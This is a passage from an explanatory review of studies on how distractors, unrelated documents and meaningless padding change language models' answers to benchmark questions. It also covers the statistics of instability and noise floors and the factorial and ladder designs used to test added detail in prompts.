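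The same researchers then wrote far easier questions with more misleading distractors. A typical prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have, with one to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities and other mathematical topics in between. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With fragments of Python code as distractors, its accuracy fell to about 80%. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered its accuracy by at most about 2 points.

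Gema and colleagues suggest that GSM-IC's distractors are easy to dismiss, whereas the probability statements look harder than the question itself. This is plausible, but the questions also differ. Counting two fruits is so trivial that a reader may suspect a trick and look for the real problem in the middle of the prompt. Adding the same probability statements to GSM8K problems would be a cleaner test.

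Distractors can even help, as in another set of questions that imitate famous puzzles. One question mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models tended to apply the solution to the birthday problem, much as they recalled the published answer to the Linda problem. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, more distractors tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, probably because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognize.

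### Unrelated documents and very long text

Added text can lower accuracy even when it doesn't resemble the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets, placing a random document, a random conversation or a "hard negative" alongside each question. A hard negative is a misleading passage that a language model writes for that question. The table shows accuracy on AIME25, a high-school mathematics competition, for five of the models.

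| Model | Nothing added (%) | Random document (%) | Random conversation (%) | Hard negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 56.0 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 45.2 |

All seven models scored lower in all three conditions, by 3 to 35 points. The hard negatives were clearly the most harmful only for DeepSeek-R1, and they lowered gpt-oss-120b's score less than unrelated text did. The competition has only 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 points and the smaller differences mean little.

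Lee and colleagues describe drops of up to 80%, which needs some explanation. The figure is a relative fall in the harmonic mean of a model's 11 scores:

H = 11 / (1/x<sub>1</sub> + 1/x<sub>2</sub> + … + 1/x<sub>11</sub>)

A single score near zero has a very large reciprocal, which pulls the whole harmonic mean down. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 10.2% to 0.8% on a test of tool use, and its harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Its ordinary average fell less, from 48.5 to 26.8, a relative loss of 45%. Some of the largest losses also occurred on questions that models had to answer from supplied documents. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on one such dataset fell from 84% to 33%. In these questions, a misleading passage competes with the evidence, so the task is quite different from ignoring a remark in a self-contained problem.

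Chatziveroglou and colleagues added far more than a sentence, filling up to 90% of each model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. They put Wikipedia pages, financial reports and news articles after a GSM8K question and introduced them as context "you may find useful". With this text added, GPT-4o answered 35 fewer of the 56 questions correctly and Gemma 2 27B answered 47 fewer, but o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered only two fewer.

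We can infer little about the effect of one sentence from these results, because the question is a tiny part of the prompt and the introduction wrongly suggests that the documents might help. Models with larger context windows also received more text. A milder experiment in the same study is closer to ordinary use. It added a few details to the question itself, for instance that Claire, who makes an omelet every morning, is a fitness enthusiast. GPT-4o's score didn't fall, while Mixtral 8x22B answered 10 fewer questions correctly. But the additions weren't purely incidental. The one about Claire ends with an instruction to consider how much she eats each day and for how many weeks, which is useful detail. The researchers also drew a new sample of questions for each experiment, so a difference of two or three questions could easily be due to chance.

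### Difficulty and reasoning effort

Problem difficulty probably explains part of the contrast between GSM-IC and GERB. When the method is obvious, a solver has little reason to try using extra information. The models averaged only 58.7% on GERB's clean problems, so the method was often not obvious.

Within GERB, though, the red herring did more harm on easier problems. Each model rated the difficulty of every problem in a separate call. The red herring lowered scores by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems that models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter they rated hardest. Much of this difference may be because models already failed many of the hardest problems without the red herring. In the hardest quarter, 42% of the pairings of a model with a problem had no correct answer in ten attempts without the red herring, compared with 14% in the easiest. When Akimitsu left out such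 pairings, the trend weakened and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Distractors may do the most harm on problems that a model can solve but not easily, but this is a guess, because none of these studies varied the difficulty while keeping the distractor the same.

The evidence on reasoning effort is partly experimental and partly correlational. Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning through the prompt, and the Claude models made more mistakes on the fruit questions when told to reason for longer, even when the prompt said they needn't use the whole allowance. Because the researchers chose the allowance, this is good evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

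In another comparison, the models decided how long to reason. The researchers collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. This correlation doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model that is already confused may write more. R1 showed no such steady decline when the researchers set its reasoning allowance, which supports that interpretation.

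Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as the added text became more similar to the question. They combined random documents, conversations and hard negatives in this analysis, so the kind of text changed along with the similarity. They argue that the length of the distractor isn't the cause, because longer distractors didn't lead to longer answers. But that analysis measured answer length rather than accuracy, so longer distractors could still cause errors.

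Distractors don't always lead to more reasoning. In GERB, the models that reason by default used about as many reasoning tokens with the red herring as without it, whereas the Qwen 3 models nearly doubled their output on the Bangla problems. A model's resistance to distractors can also vary. Claude Sonnet 4 lost no accuracy in GERB, where its extended reasoning was off, but it became less accurate on the fruit questions as it reasoned for longer.

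### Possible mechanisms

Distracted models usually still produce a complete solution. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the red herring reduced the share of answers with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, nearly as large a drop as in accuracy. The final answer followed from the written reasoning about 85% of the time with or without the red herring, so most errors occur within the solution and not at the last step, though these marks don't show whether a model misused the passage or slipped in the algebra. The evidence for "more confident" in the paper's title is weaker. The models rated problems with a red herring as 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale, which was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.071), and a difficulty rating is not the same as confidence in an answer.

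One proposed mechanism involves attention, which determines how strongly each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. Lee and colleagues examined Qwen3 4B Thinking on the counting questions with mathematical distractors. The model's attention to the distractor was far higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is again a correlation, from one small model. A model that has started to calculate with an irrelevant number has to attend to that number, so the higher attention could be a result of the mistake. Researchers could test the explanation by weakening attention to the distractor during a run and checking whether the model then answers correctly.

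A model may also assign a quantity to the wrong person. In one of the Bangla problems, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2 and packs the rest in bags of 2, which makes 14 bags. The distractors mention 50 lollipops in a shop, 18 that belong to Jean's sister and a friend who eats 3 a day. Gemma 3 12B added both the sister's and the shop's lollipops to Jean's and answered 48. Qwen 3 8B added only the sister's and answered 23.

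The high error rates for other people's quantities fit this explanation, and they come from an experiment that tested different types of distractor on the same problems. But the matching unit could also explain the errors, because adding another person's lollipops to Jean's gives a sensible-looking total, while adding hours to miles doesn't. An irrelevant detail about Jean's own lollipops, such as how many are red, would help separate the two explanations.

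The remaining explanation is that models treat everything in a question as relevant, as people normally do. In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described relevance as one of the principles speakers expect each other to follow. School problems encourage the same habit, since most contain only the numbers the solver needs. Someone told that five rolls are slightly smaller would naturally wonder whether the baker can sell them. Qwen 3 8B's reasoning about the lollipops fits this explanation, since it includes questions about whether Jean might have bought the ones in the shop and how many days the friend's habit lasted.

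Gema and colleagues likewise noticed attempts to use all the information in the prompt in the models' written reasoning. This is weak evidence at best, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Shi and colleagues found that worked examples with irrelevant information help, which also suggests this tendency, since such examples show that some of the text can be ignored. A direct test would add a sentence stating that the problem may contain unneeded information, and compare its effect on problems with and without a distractor.

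### Training models to leave distractors out

If models make errors because they use irrelevant quantities in the calculation, it may help to make them mark explicitly which quantities to use. Al Nazi and colleagues had models write each solution as a graph, a list of quantities and operations, each labeled as a distractor or not. A program then calculates only the part that leads to the answer.

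When distractors were added to the problems, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy with ordinary step-by-step prompting fell by 22.5 points on MGSM and 23.6 on MSVAMP. With the graph format, it fell by 12.7 and 13.1 points before training and by 14.4 and 12.0 after, so the format accounts for the improvement in robustness. Training mainly made the model better at writing graphs, which raised its accuracy on the original MGSM problems from 60.4% to 78.4%. In a simpler version of the training, accuracy on the altered MSVAMP problems was 65.4% with the labels and 60.4% without them.

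Lee and colleagues trained models by rewarding them for quoting the helpful part of a prompt as well as for answering correctly. This training raised the average score on their noisy tests, but the mathematics results were less impressive. On AIME25 with hard negatives, Qwen3 4B improved from 14.4% to 25.5% with both rewards, and to 27.2% with the reward for correct answers alone. Qwen3 30B's score barely changed.

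Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, trained small models to solve problems in symbols before using any numbers. In the baker's question, the 12 trays, 8 rolls and 71 sold would become in0, in1 and in2. The trained model writes a solution with these symbols, and a script extracts the equations:

out0 = in0 × in1; out1 = out0 − in2

An equation solver then puts the numbers back and obtains 25. The models first learned to imitate symbolic solutions of this kind. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different solutions and receives rewards for good ones. One reward depended on the final answer and another on how closely the equations matched a reference solution:

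reward = maximum × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer solution)

The edit distance is the number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one solution into the other. The baker's two equations contain 11 symbols, including the semicolon. If a model also subtracted the five smaller rolls (; out2 = out1 − in3), its solution would have 17 symbols, six of them unneeded. The model would receive 1 − 6/17, or 65%, of this reward and nothing for the final answer.

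Gao and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, another collection of altered GSM8K problems. On GSM-Plus, the method almost eliminated the average drop in accuracy from changed numbers and considerably reduced the drop from an added distractor. But a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, first picked out the conditions that could be used to answer the question and replaced them with symbols, so it may have filtered out some of the distractors before the small model began. A fair test of the training would compare the trained models with untrained ones of the same size on the same prepared questions.

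## Can accuracy stay the same while the answers change?

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 arithmetic problems. When an experimenter adds a sentence to each problem, the model gets 8 of those 80 wrong and 8 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, although 16 results changed. McNemar's test only compares gains with losses, so z is 0 and the test detects no difference. Small average effects, such as the 0.3-point drop that Xu and colleagues found with new names, could therefore hide many changes to individual answers.

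But sampling noise also produces gains and losses that cancel, as it did when Kübler and colleagues ran the same questions twice. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran four models twice on 6,596 versions of 902 GSM8K problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, with about as many gains as losses.

### Meaningless words before the question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured how far the effect of added text exceeds sampling noise. They placed invented words such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa" before questions from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). A program made each word from three to eight random letters and joined the words into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. Unlike distractors that look relevant, these words contain no information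 that a model could misuse in a solution.

Eight models answered 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the other benchmarks. They answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice after each of the ten texts. Six models had reasoning switched off, and the other two used their lowest reasoning setting. Another language model graded the answers.

Let *s*<sub>i0</sub> be the chance that a model answers item *i* correctly without the extra text, and *s*<sub>ij</sub> its chance after text *j*. With *M* = 10 texts, the change for that item is

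Δ<sub>i</sub> = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>j</sub> *s*<sub>ij</sub> − *s*<sub>i0</sub>

The average of Δ<sub>i</sub> over all *N* items is the ordinary change in accuracy. Instability (INS) is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

INS = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> |Δ<sub>i</sub>|

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average fall among the *m* items that fell most, where *m* is a tenth of *N*:

WTD = −(1/*m*) Σ<sub>worst m</sub> Δ<sub>i</sub>

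If the model in the invented case always gave the same answer to the same prompt, its accuracy change would be 0 and its instability would be 16%. Its worst-tail degradation would be 80%, because eight of the ten worst items would go from always right to always wrong and the other two wouldn't change.

Instability, unlike a flip rate, does not count a switch from one wrong answer to another. Divergence measures on answer probabilities would detect that switch. Instability is also averaged over the ten texts, so an item that becomes easier after some texts and harder after others can look stable, and the measure may miss some of the effect of any particular text.

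### How much change would chance produce?

Take an item that a model solves half the time, and suppose the added text does nothing. Over 20 runs, the model's success rate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11.2 points. The difference between two separate sets of 20 runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 15.8 points. For a bell curve, the average distance from the center is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations:

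15.8 × 0.80 ≈ 12.6 points

An exact calculation from the coin-toss model gives 12.5. Across 500 such items, the increases and decreases would nearly cancel in the average, but instability would still be about 12.5% because it doesn't depend on the direction of change. This value is the noise floor, the score a measure gives when there is no effect.

Real benchmarks have a lower floor because models solve many items nearly every time and others almost never. An item that a model always solves adds no noise, and one that it solves 90% of the time adds about 7 points. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the floor was 2.2 points, compared with an observed instability of 4.6. Worst-tail degradation has a much higher floor because the items that seem to have fallen most include many that just had unlucky runs. GPT-5.5's observed worst-tail degradation was 20.6 points, including a floor of 10.6.

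To estimate the floor, Zhang and colleagues used only the 20 answers that each model gave to a question without the extra text. They randomly drew one set of these answers to represent the bare condition and ten more to represent the ten texts, then calculated both measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average result from the observed figure.

The correction is approximate, as they acknowledge. It subtracts too much when the text has a large real effect, because noise then shrinks the observed change as often as it enlarges it. It subtracts too little for an item that a model solves 98% of the time, because 20 runs often contain no errors and the program then treats the item as free of noise.

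A second check of worst-tail degradation used half the runs to choose the worst tenth of the items and the other half to measure how far those items fell, so bad luck in the first half couldn't affect the measurement. The falls were larger than the corrected figures in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, so the large losses on the worst items aren't due to chance.

### Small averages and larger changes

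The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro. Except for accuracy, all figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without extra text (%) | Average change | Instability, observed | Instability, corrected | Worst-tail degradation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
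| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

In the clearest case, GPT-4.1's average accuracy didn't change, but its corrected instability was 4.3 points, which means that gains and losses of about 2.2 points each canceled out. On the worst tenth of the items, its chance of a correct answer fell by about 20 points.

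Across all four benchmarks, average accuracy changed by no more than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations. The exceptions include the study's highest instability, 13.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA. That model's average accuracy rose by 8.5 points, so a large effect was visible from the average alone. Low instability can also mislead. GPT-4.1's instability on Humanity's Last Exam was only 1.0 point, but it solved just 3.8% of those questions to begin with, so it had few correct answers that could become wrong.

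Meaningless text can help almost as often as it hurts because the bare question is only one of many possible prompts for the same item, and it isn't necessarily the one the model answers best. If it is no better than the others on average, replacing it should produce about as many gains as losses.

### Which items change?

Different models changed on different items. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02). Because noise pulls correlations toward zero, Zhang and colleagues also split each model's own runs in half. The two halves correlated at 0.73 on average, so each model's pattern is largely repeatable. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have measured at least 0.22 despite the noise.

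Out of 500 questions, the 50 on which one model degraded most and the 50 on which another did had about 8 in common, while chance alone would produce 5. That overlap is too small to identify a set of questions that are fragile for every model, so removing some questions wouldn't make the benchmark stable for all models.

Questions that three language models judged ambiguous weren't more prone to change. Questions that a model solved only some of the time without the extra text tended to change more, though not in a predictable direction. The correlation between this uncertainty and the squared change was 0.66 when both came from the same runs and 0.21 when they came from separate ones. The first figure is inflated because chance variation in the runs without the extra text affects both quantities.

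### Type and length of the added text

Zhang and colleagues tried three other kinds of irrelevant text on GPT-5.4: random tokens, web pages and a conversation in which the model had answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All of them caused instability, and the conversation caused the most. Of the four kinds of text, the pseudo-words caused the worst losses on MMLU-Pro but the mildest on SimpleQA. The changes caused by different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so which questions are fragile for a model depends partly on what the added text contains.

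Adding as few as ten tokens, or about three pseudo-words, had a noticeable effect. Instability generally grew with longer texts, although GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped growing after 100 tokens. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with very long padding therefore can't identify the items on which one extra sentence would change the result.

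### Reasoning reduces the changes

Models became much more stable when they reasoned before answering. For GPT-5.4, a low reasoning setting sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation, but raising the setting from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. When GPT-4.1 was told to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, its worst-tail degradation fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, probably because reasoning helps less when a question depends on remembering a fact.

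One printed example suggests why the improvement is so large. When asked for 22 / 2 + 9 without the extra text, GPT-5.4 began its reply with 19, calculated 20 and then corrected itself. After the pseudo-words, it began with 19 again and miscalculated 11 + 9 to match. Both replies started with a wrong answer because the model chose an option before doing the sum. The prompt in the main experiment allows this order, since it asked for an answer "along with a brief explanation". Among MMLU-Pro questions whose accuracy changed by more than 20 points, calculation slips made up 62% of the errors that the pseudo-words introduced for GPT-5.4. With high reasoning effort, such slips largely disappeared, but the model still sometimes applied the wrong rule or solved a different problem from the one asked.

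Training can increase instability even as it improves accuracy. On MMLU, instruction tuning raised Gemma 4 12B's accuracy from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. In this part of the study, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, so greater confidence may explain some of the rise in degradation. A drop in that probability from 99% to 1% counts far more than a drop from 60% to 40%, though the preferred answer changes in both cases.

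### Right every time

Another way to look beyond the average is to give credit only when a model is right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

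The five best of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of the families. The weakest model passed 18.6% of the families.

This rule can lower a model's score even if the choice of variant has no effect on its accuracy. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would pass about 70% of the families (0.978<sup>16</sup>). It passed far more than that, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families.

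The rule also doesn't distinguish sampling noise from sensitivity to variation. A model fails a family whether it makes one random error in 16 answers or gets one variant wrong every time. Comparing the family score with the share of single questions that a model answers correctly all four times doesn't separate the two causes, because 16 correct answers are harder to get than four even when the variants make no difference. Under the same assumption of independence, Astra would answer 91% of single questions correctly all four times. A fairer control would be to ask one question 16 times.

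Even when the tasks stay the same, an agent's overall success rate can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an AI agent called Sonnet attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It succeeded in 19.3% of the attempts but completed only 12 tasks (13.8%) every time. It completed another 12 at least once but not always.

The scores on *Humanity's First Exam* also aren't typical of scores on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. About 58% of the questions include an image, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, and visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. That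 is below the best models' single-try scores, but nobody knows how many families a person would pass under the same rule.

### When the average is enough

Average accuracy is enough for someone who uses many answers and considers every error about equally bad. A teacher who corrects a model's solutions to the 100 problems in the invented example has 20 mistakes to fix with or without the added sentence. The average is also enough for someone who has a single question and doesn't know how the model performs on it, since the chance of a correct answer is 80% either way.

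Changes to individual answers matter when someone has checked those answers and expects them to stay correct. Suppose a pharmacy tests a chatbot on 100 questions about doses, approves the 80 it answers correctly and blocks the rest. The pharmacy then adds a paragraph about opening hours to the prompt. If this has the same effect as the added sentence, eight of the 80 approved answers become wrong. The chatbot could also now answer eight of the other questions correctly, but this doesn't help because those questions are blocked.

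Single errors also matter when each step depends on the one before. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, a chain of 23 steps has just over a 50% chance of containing at least one error.

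## How can detail be added in ordered steps?

Most of the experiments so far compare a question with and without one addition. Everyday questions contain several details, and the effect of one can depend on which others are present. A ladder starts with a bare question and adds details one at a time in a fixed order, measuring how accuracy changes. A factorial design tests combinations of details, so it also shows whether the order in which they are added changes the effect of each. Researchers have tried versions of both on language models. Extra distractors lowered accuracy, while useful detail raised it by 30 points or more when the shorter version lacked something the model needed, and by very little when it didn't.

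### When one version is more detailed than another

Version B is more detailed than version A if it contains everything in A and something more. The running example can take three incidental details, shown here in italics:

> *In Kenya,* a baker *named Marta* bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls each and sells 71 rolls. *On one tray, 5 rolls are slightly smaller than the others.* How many rolls are left?

Each of the three details can be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The version with Marta and Kenya is more detailed than the one with Marta alone. But the version with only Marta and the one with only Kenya can't be ranked by detail, because each contains something the other lacks. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave pairs unranked a partial order. Here, 9 of the 28 possible pairs are unranked. With five details there are 32 versions, and 285 of the 496 pairs are unranked.

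A detail ladder starts from the bare version and adds one detail at each step. Any of the three details can come first and either of the other two second, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible ladders. With five details, there would be 120.

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, applied partial ordering to programming problems. They produced 41 prompts for each problem, from a bare function heading to a step-by-step description of the solution. However, they ranked the prompts by word limit or by the share of the text that remained. This doesn't guarantee that a longer prompt contains everything in a shorter one, since a 50-word summary can include a fact that a 75-word summary leaves out.

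### The same detail on different ladders

Suppose a model answers a large set of items like the baker's, each in all eight versions, with these invented accuracies:

| Details present | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Marta | 90 |
| Kenya | 88 |
| Smaller rolls | 80 |
| Marta, Kenya | 88 |
| Marta, smaller rolls | 80 |
| Kenya, smaller rolls | 70 |
| All three | 66 |

The next table shows how many points accuracy changes when each detail joins the question, for all six ladders.

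| Order of the ladder | Marta | Kenya | Smaller rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta, Kenya, rolls | 0 | −2 | −22 |
| Marta, rolls, Kenya | 0 | −14 | −10 |
| Kenya, Marta, rolls | 0 | −2 | −22 |
| Kenya, rolls, Marta | −4 | −2 | −18 |
| Rolls, Marta, Kenya | 0 | −14 | −10 |
| Rolls, Kenya, Marta | −4 | −10 | −10 |
| Average | −1.3 | −7.3 | −15.3 |

Every ladder ends 24 points below the bare version, but how much of the loss follows each detail depends on the order. Adding Kenya lowers the score by 2 points when it comes first and by 14 when it comes last. An experimenter who ran only the ladder in the top row would report that the country hardly matters, while one who started with the smaller rolls and ended with Kenya would report that the country does more harm than the distractor.

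The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The values add up to the full 24 points, but they don't show that the Kenya detail lowers the score mostly when the smaller rolls are also present.

Two details interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is there. In the versions without Marta, the smaller rolls cost 18 points when the question mentions Kenya and 10 when it doesn't:

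interaction = (70 − 88) − (80 − 90) = −8 points

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses a related formula for prompts that combine an output format, a persona and a level of urgency. Each has three settings, giving 27 prompts. The paper defines the three-way interaction as the result for the full combination minus the result predicted by adding the separate effects. In the invented data, that is 66 − (90 + 0 − 2 − 10) = −12 points. But 8 of those 12 points appear when the prompt includes Kenya and the smaller rolls but not Marta, so only 4 depend on having all three details. Statisticians usually use "three-way interaction" only for that remainder.

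### Comparing the designs

| Design | Versions of the baker's question | Number for 3 details | Number for 5 details |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detail at a time | Bare; Marta; Kenya; rolls | 4 | 6 |
| One ladder | Bare; Marta; Marta and Kenya; all three | 4 | 6 |
| Two ladders in opposite orders | The ladder above, plus rolls; rolls and Kenya | 6 | 10 |
| Full factorial | All combinations | 8 | 32 |
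| Half of a factorial | Marta; Kenya; rolls; all three | 4 | 16 |

Testing one detail at a time shows what each detail does to an otherwise bare item, but it can't predict the effect of combining them. In the invented data, adding the separate effects predicts 78% accuracy with all three details, which is 12 points too high. A single ladder also needs few test runs, and it suits cases where the order has a practical meaning, such as a company's prompt that grows by one paragraph each month.

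Running two ladders in opposite orders shows whether order matters, at least for the first and last details. Adding the smaller rolls lowered the score by 10 points at the start of one ladder and by 22 at the end of the other. With three details, there is little reason to run more than two ladders, because three ladders that each start with a different detail and rotate the order already use all eight versions.

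A full factorial design gives the effect of each detail averaged over every combination of the others. The four versions with the smaller-rolls detail average 74% and the four without it average 89%, a difference of −15 points. With 1,600 answers in total, testing one detail at a time puts 400 answers in each of four versions, so each comparison has 400 answers on each side. The factorial design puts only 200 in each of eight versions, but every comparison uses all 1,600 answers, with 800 on each side.

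A fractional factorial design tests only some of the combinations. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) shows how to choose them for three factors. Each detail is coded +1 if present and −1 if absent. The four versions cover every combination of the first two details, and the third detail's value is the product of the first two. If Marta and Kenya are both absent, the product is (−1) × (−1) = +1, so that version includes the smaller rolls. The last row of the table lists the four versions.

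With only these four versions, the estimated effect of the name Marta is the average of 90 and 66 minus the average of 88 and 80, or −6 points, compared with −1 in the full design. The error arises because Marta appears exactly when Kenya and the smaller rolls are both present or both absent, so the estimate for the name also includes half of their interaction, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

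The problem is milder with more details. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes to the training of small language models. These 16 are enough to estimate the effect of each change and the interaction between each pair separately, provided that interactions among three or more changes are small. Each combination contains one, three or five changes, so the set leaves out the baseline, which has none. An experimenter who wants to include the bare question can use the other 16 combinations, which contain none, two or four details.

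Testing a smaller fraction of the possible prompt versions can cover more details but gives less information about how they interact. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review of such designs, describes one that covers seven factors in 16 runs instead of 128. If each factor is a detail and each run a prompt version, 16 versions allow only 15 independent comparisons, too few to estimate the 7 single effects and 21 pair interactions separately.

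Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, tested which of 15 prompt components help Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. They put exactly three components in each prompt and tested 21 of the 455 possible combinations. Each component appears in about four prompts, but each pair appears together in only 0.6 prompts on average. A design like this can pick out promising components for a closer test, but it can't form a ladder, because no prompt contains all the components of another.

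### Four scales of detail

"More detail" can refer to several scales, which don't always agree.

| Scale | Less | More |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details | A baker named Marta | In Kenya, a baker named Marta |
| Length | 5 rolls are slightly smaller | 5 rolls are just a little bit smaller in size |
| Specificity | A baker in an African country | A baker in Kenya |
| Closeness to the solution | First find how many rolls the baker made | The baker made 96 rolls in all |

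Adding more details doesn't always add more words. Naming Marta and Kenya adds two details in four words, while mentioning the smaller rolls adds one detail in eleven. "Kenya" is more specific than "an African country", which is more specific than "a country", but it is the shortest of the three. On a specificity ladder, each version implies the previous one instead of repeating its words.

Making a prompt more specific can also change the question. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked AI assistants for product recommendations with steadily narrower requests. One ladder ran from "CRM" (software for managing customer relationships) to "CRM for SaaS" (companies that sell online software) to "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people". Two versions from the same ladder shared on average only 13% of the brands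 recommended in either, compared with 50% to 61% for two runs of the same prompt. The low overlap may reflect the changed question rather than instability, because a small startup may need different software from a large company. A specificity ladder tests reasoning only if the added detail leaves the correct answer unchanged, as Kenya does in the baker's question.

Useful and incidental details belong in separate sequences. Suppose an incidental sentence about smaller rolls lowers accuracy by 10 points, and the next step adds a useful sentence, "The baker made 96 rolls in all", that raises it by 10. The most detailed version then scores the same as the bare one, and an experimenter who compares only those two versions will conclude that detail doesn't matter. An experimenter can also test whether the useful sentence offsets the effect of the incidental one, but that requires four versions: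 one with neither sentence, one with each sentence alone, and one with both.

### Detail in survey experiments with people

Political scientists face a similar choice when they write short scenarios for survey experiments. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three dimensions: whether the situation is hypothetical or real, who the actors are, and how much context surrounds the part that the experiment varies. An arithmetic item can vary in the same ways. It can begin "Imagine a baker" or "Last Tuesday, a baker", the baker can be anonymous or famous, and the text can describe the bakery at length or not at all.

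They also distinguish "filler" context, which only adds text, from "charged" context, which may affect how people respond to the rest of the scenario. The color of the bakery's door would be filler, while a distractor is closer to charged context.

Brutger and colleagues repeated and extended three earlier experiments, each with more than 4,000 people. The first asked about a trade deal and varied how many jobs the United States and another country would gain or lose. The second varied how well a conventional attack would work compared with a nuclear one, and the third varied which party's politician endorsed an immigration policy.

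Calling the situation hypothetical made no significant difference in any of the experiments. Who the actors were mostly didn't matter either. In the nuclear experiment, the results were similar whether the target was Syria, Bolivia, an invented country called Malaguay or simply "a foreign country". But endorsements from Donald Trump or Joe Biden had a stronger effect than those from an invented politician.

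Added context weakened the main effects without reversing them. In the trade experiment, charged context significantly reduced the influence of the job figures, while filler did not. This alone doesn't prove that the two kinds of context differ in their effects. People who read more context also remembered the key information less well. *Abstraction in Experimental Design* (2022), a book by four of the same researchers, reaches the same conclusions from a range of survey experiments.

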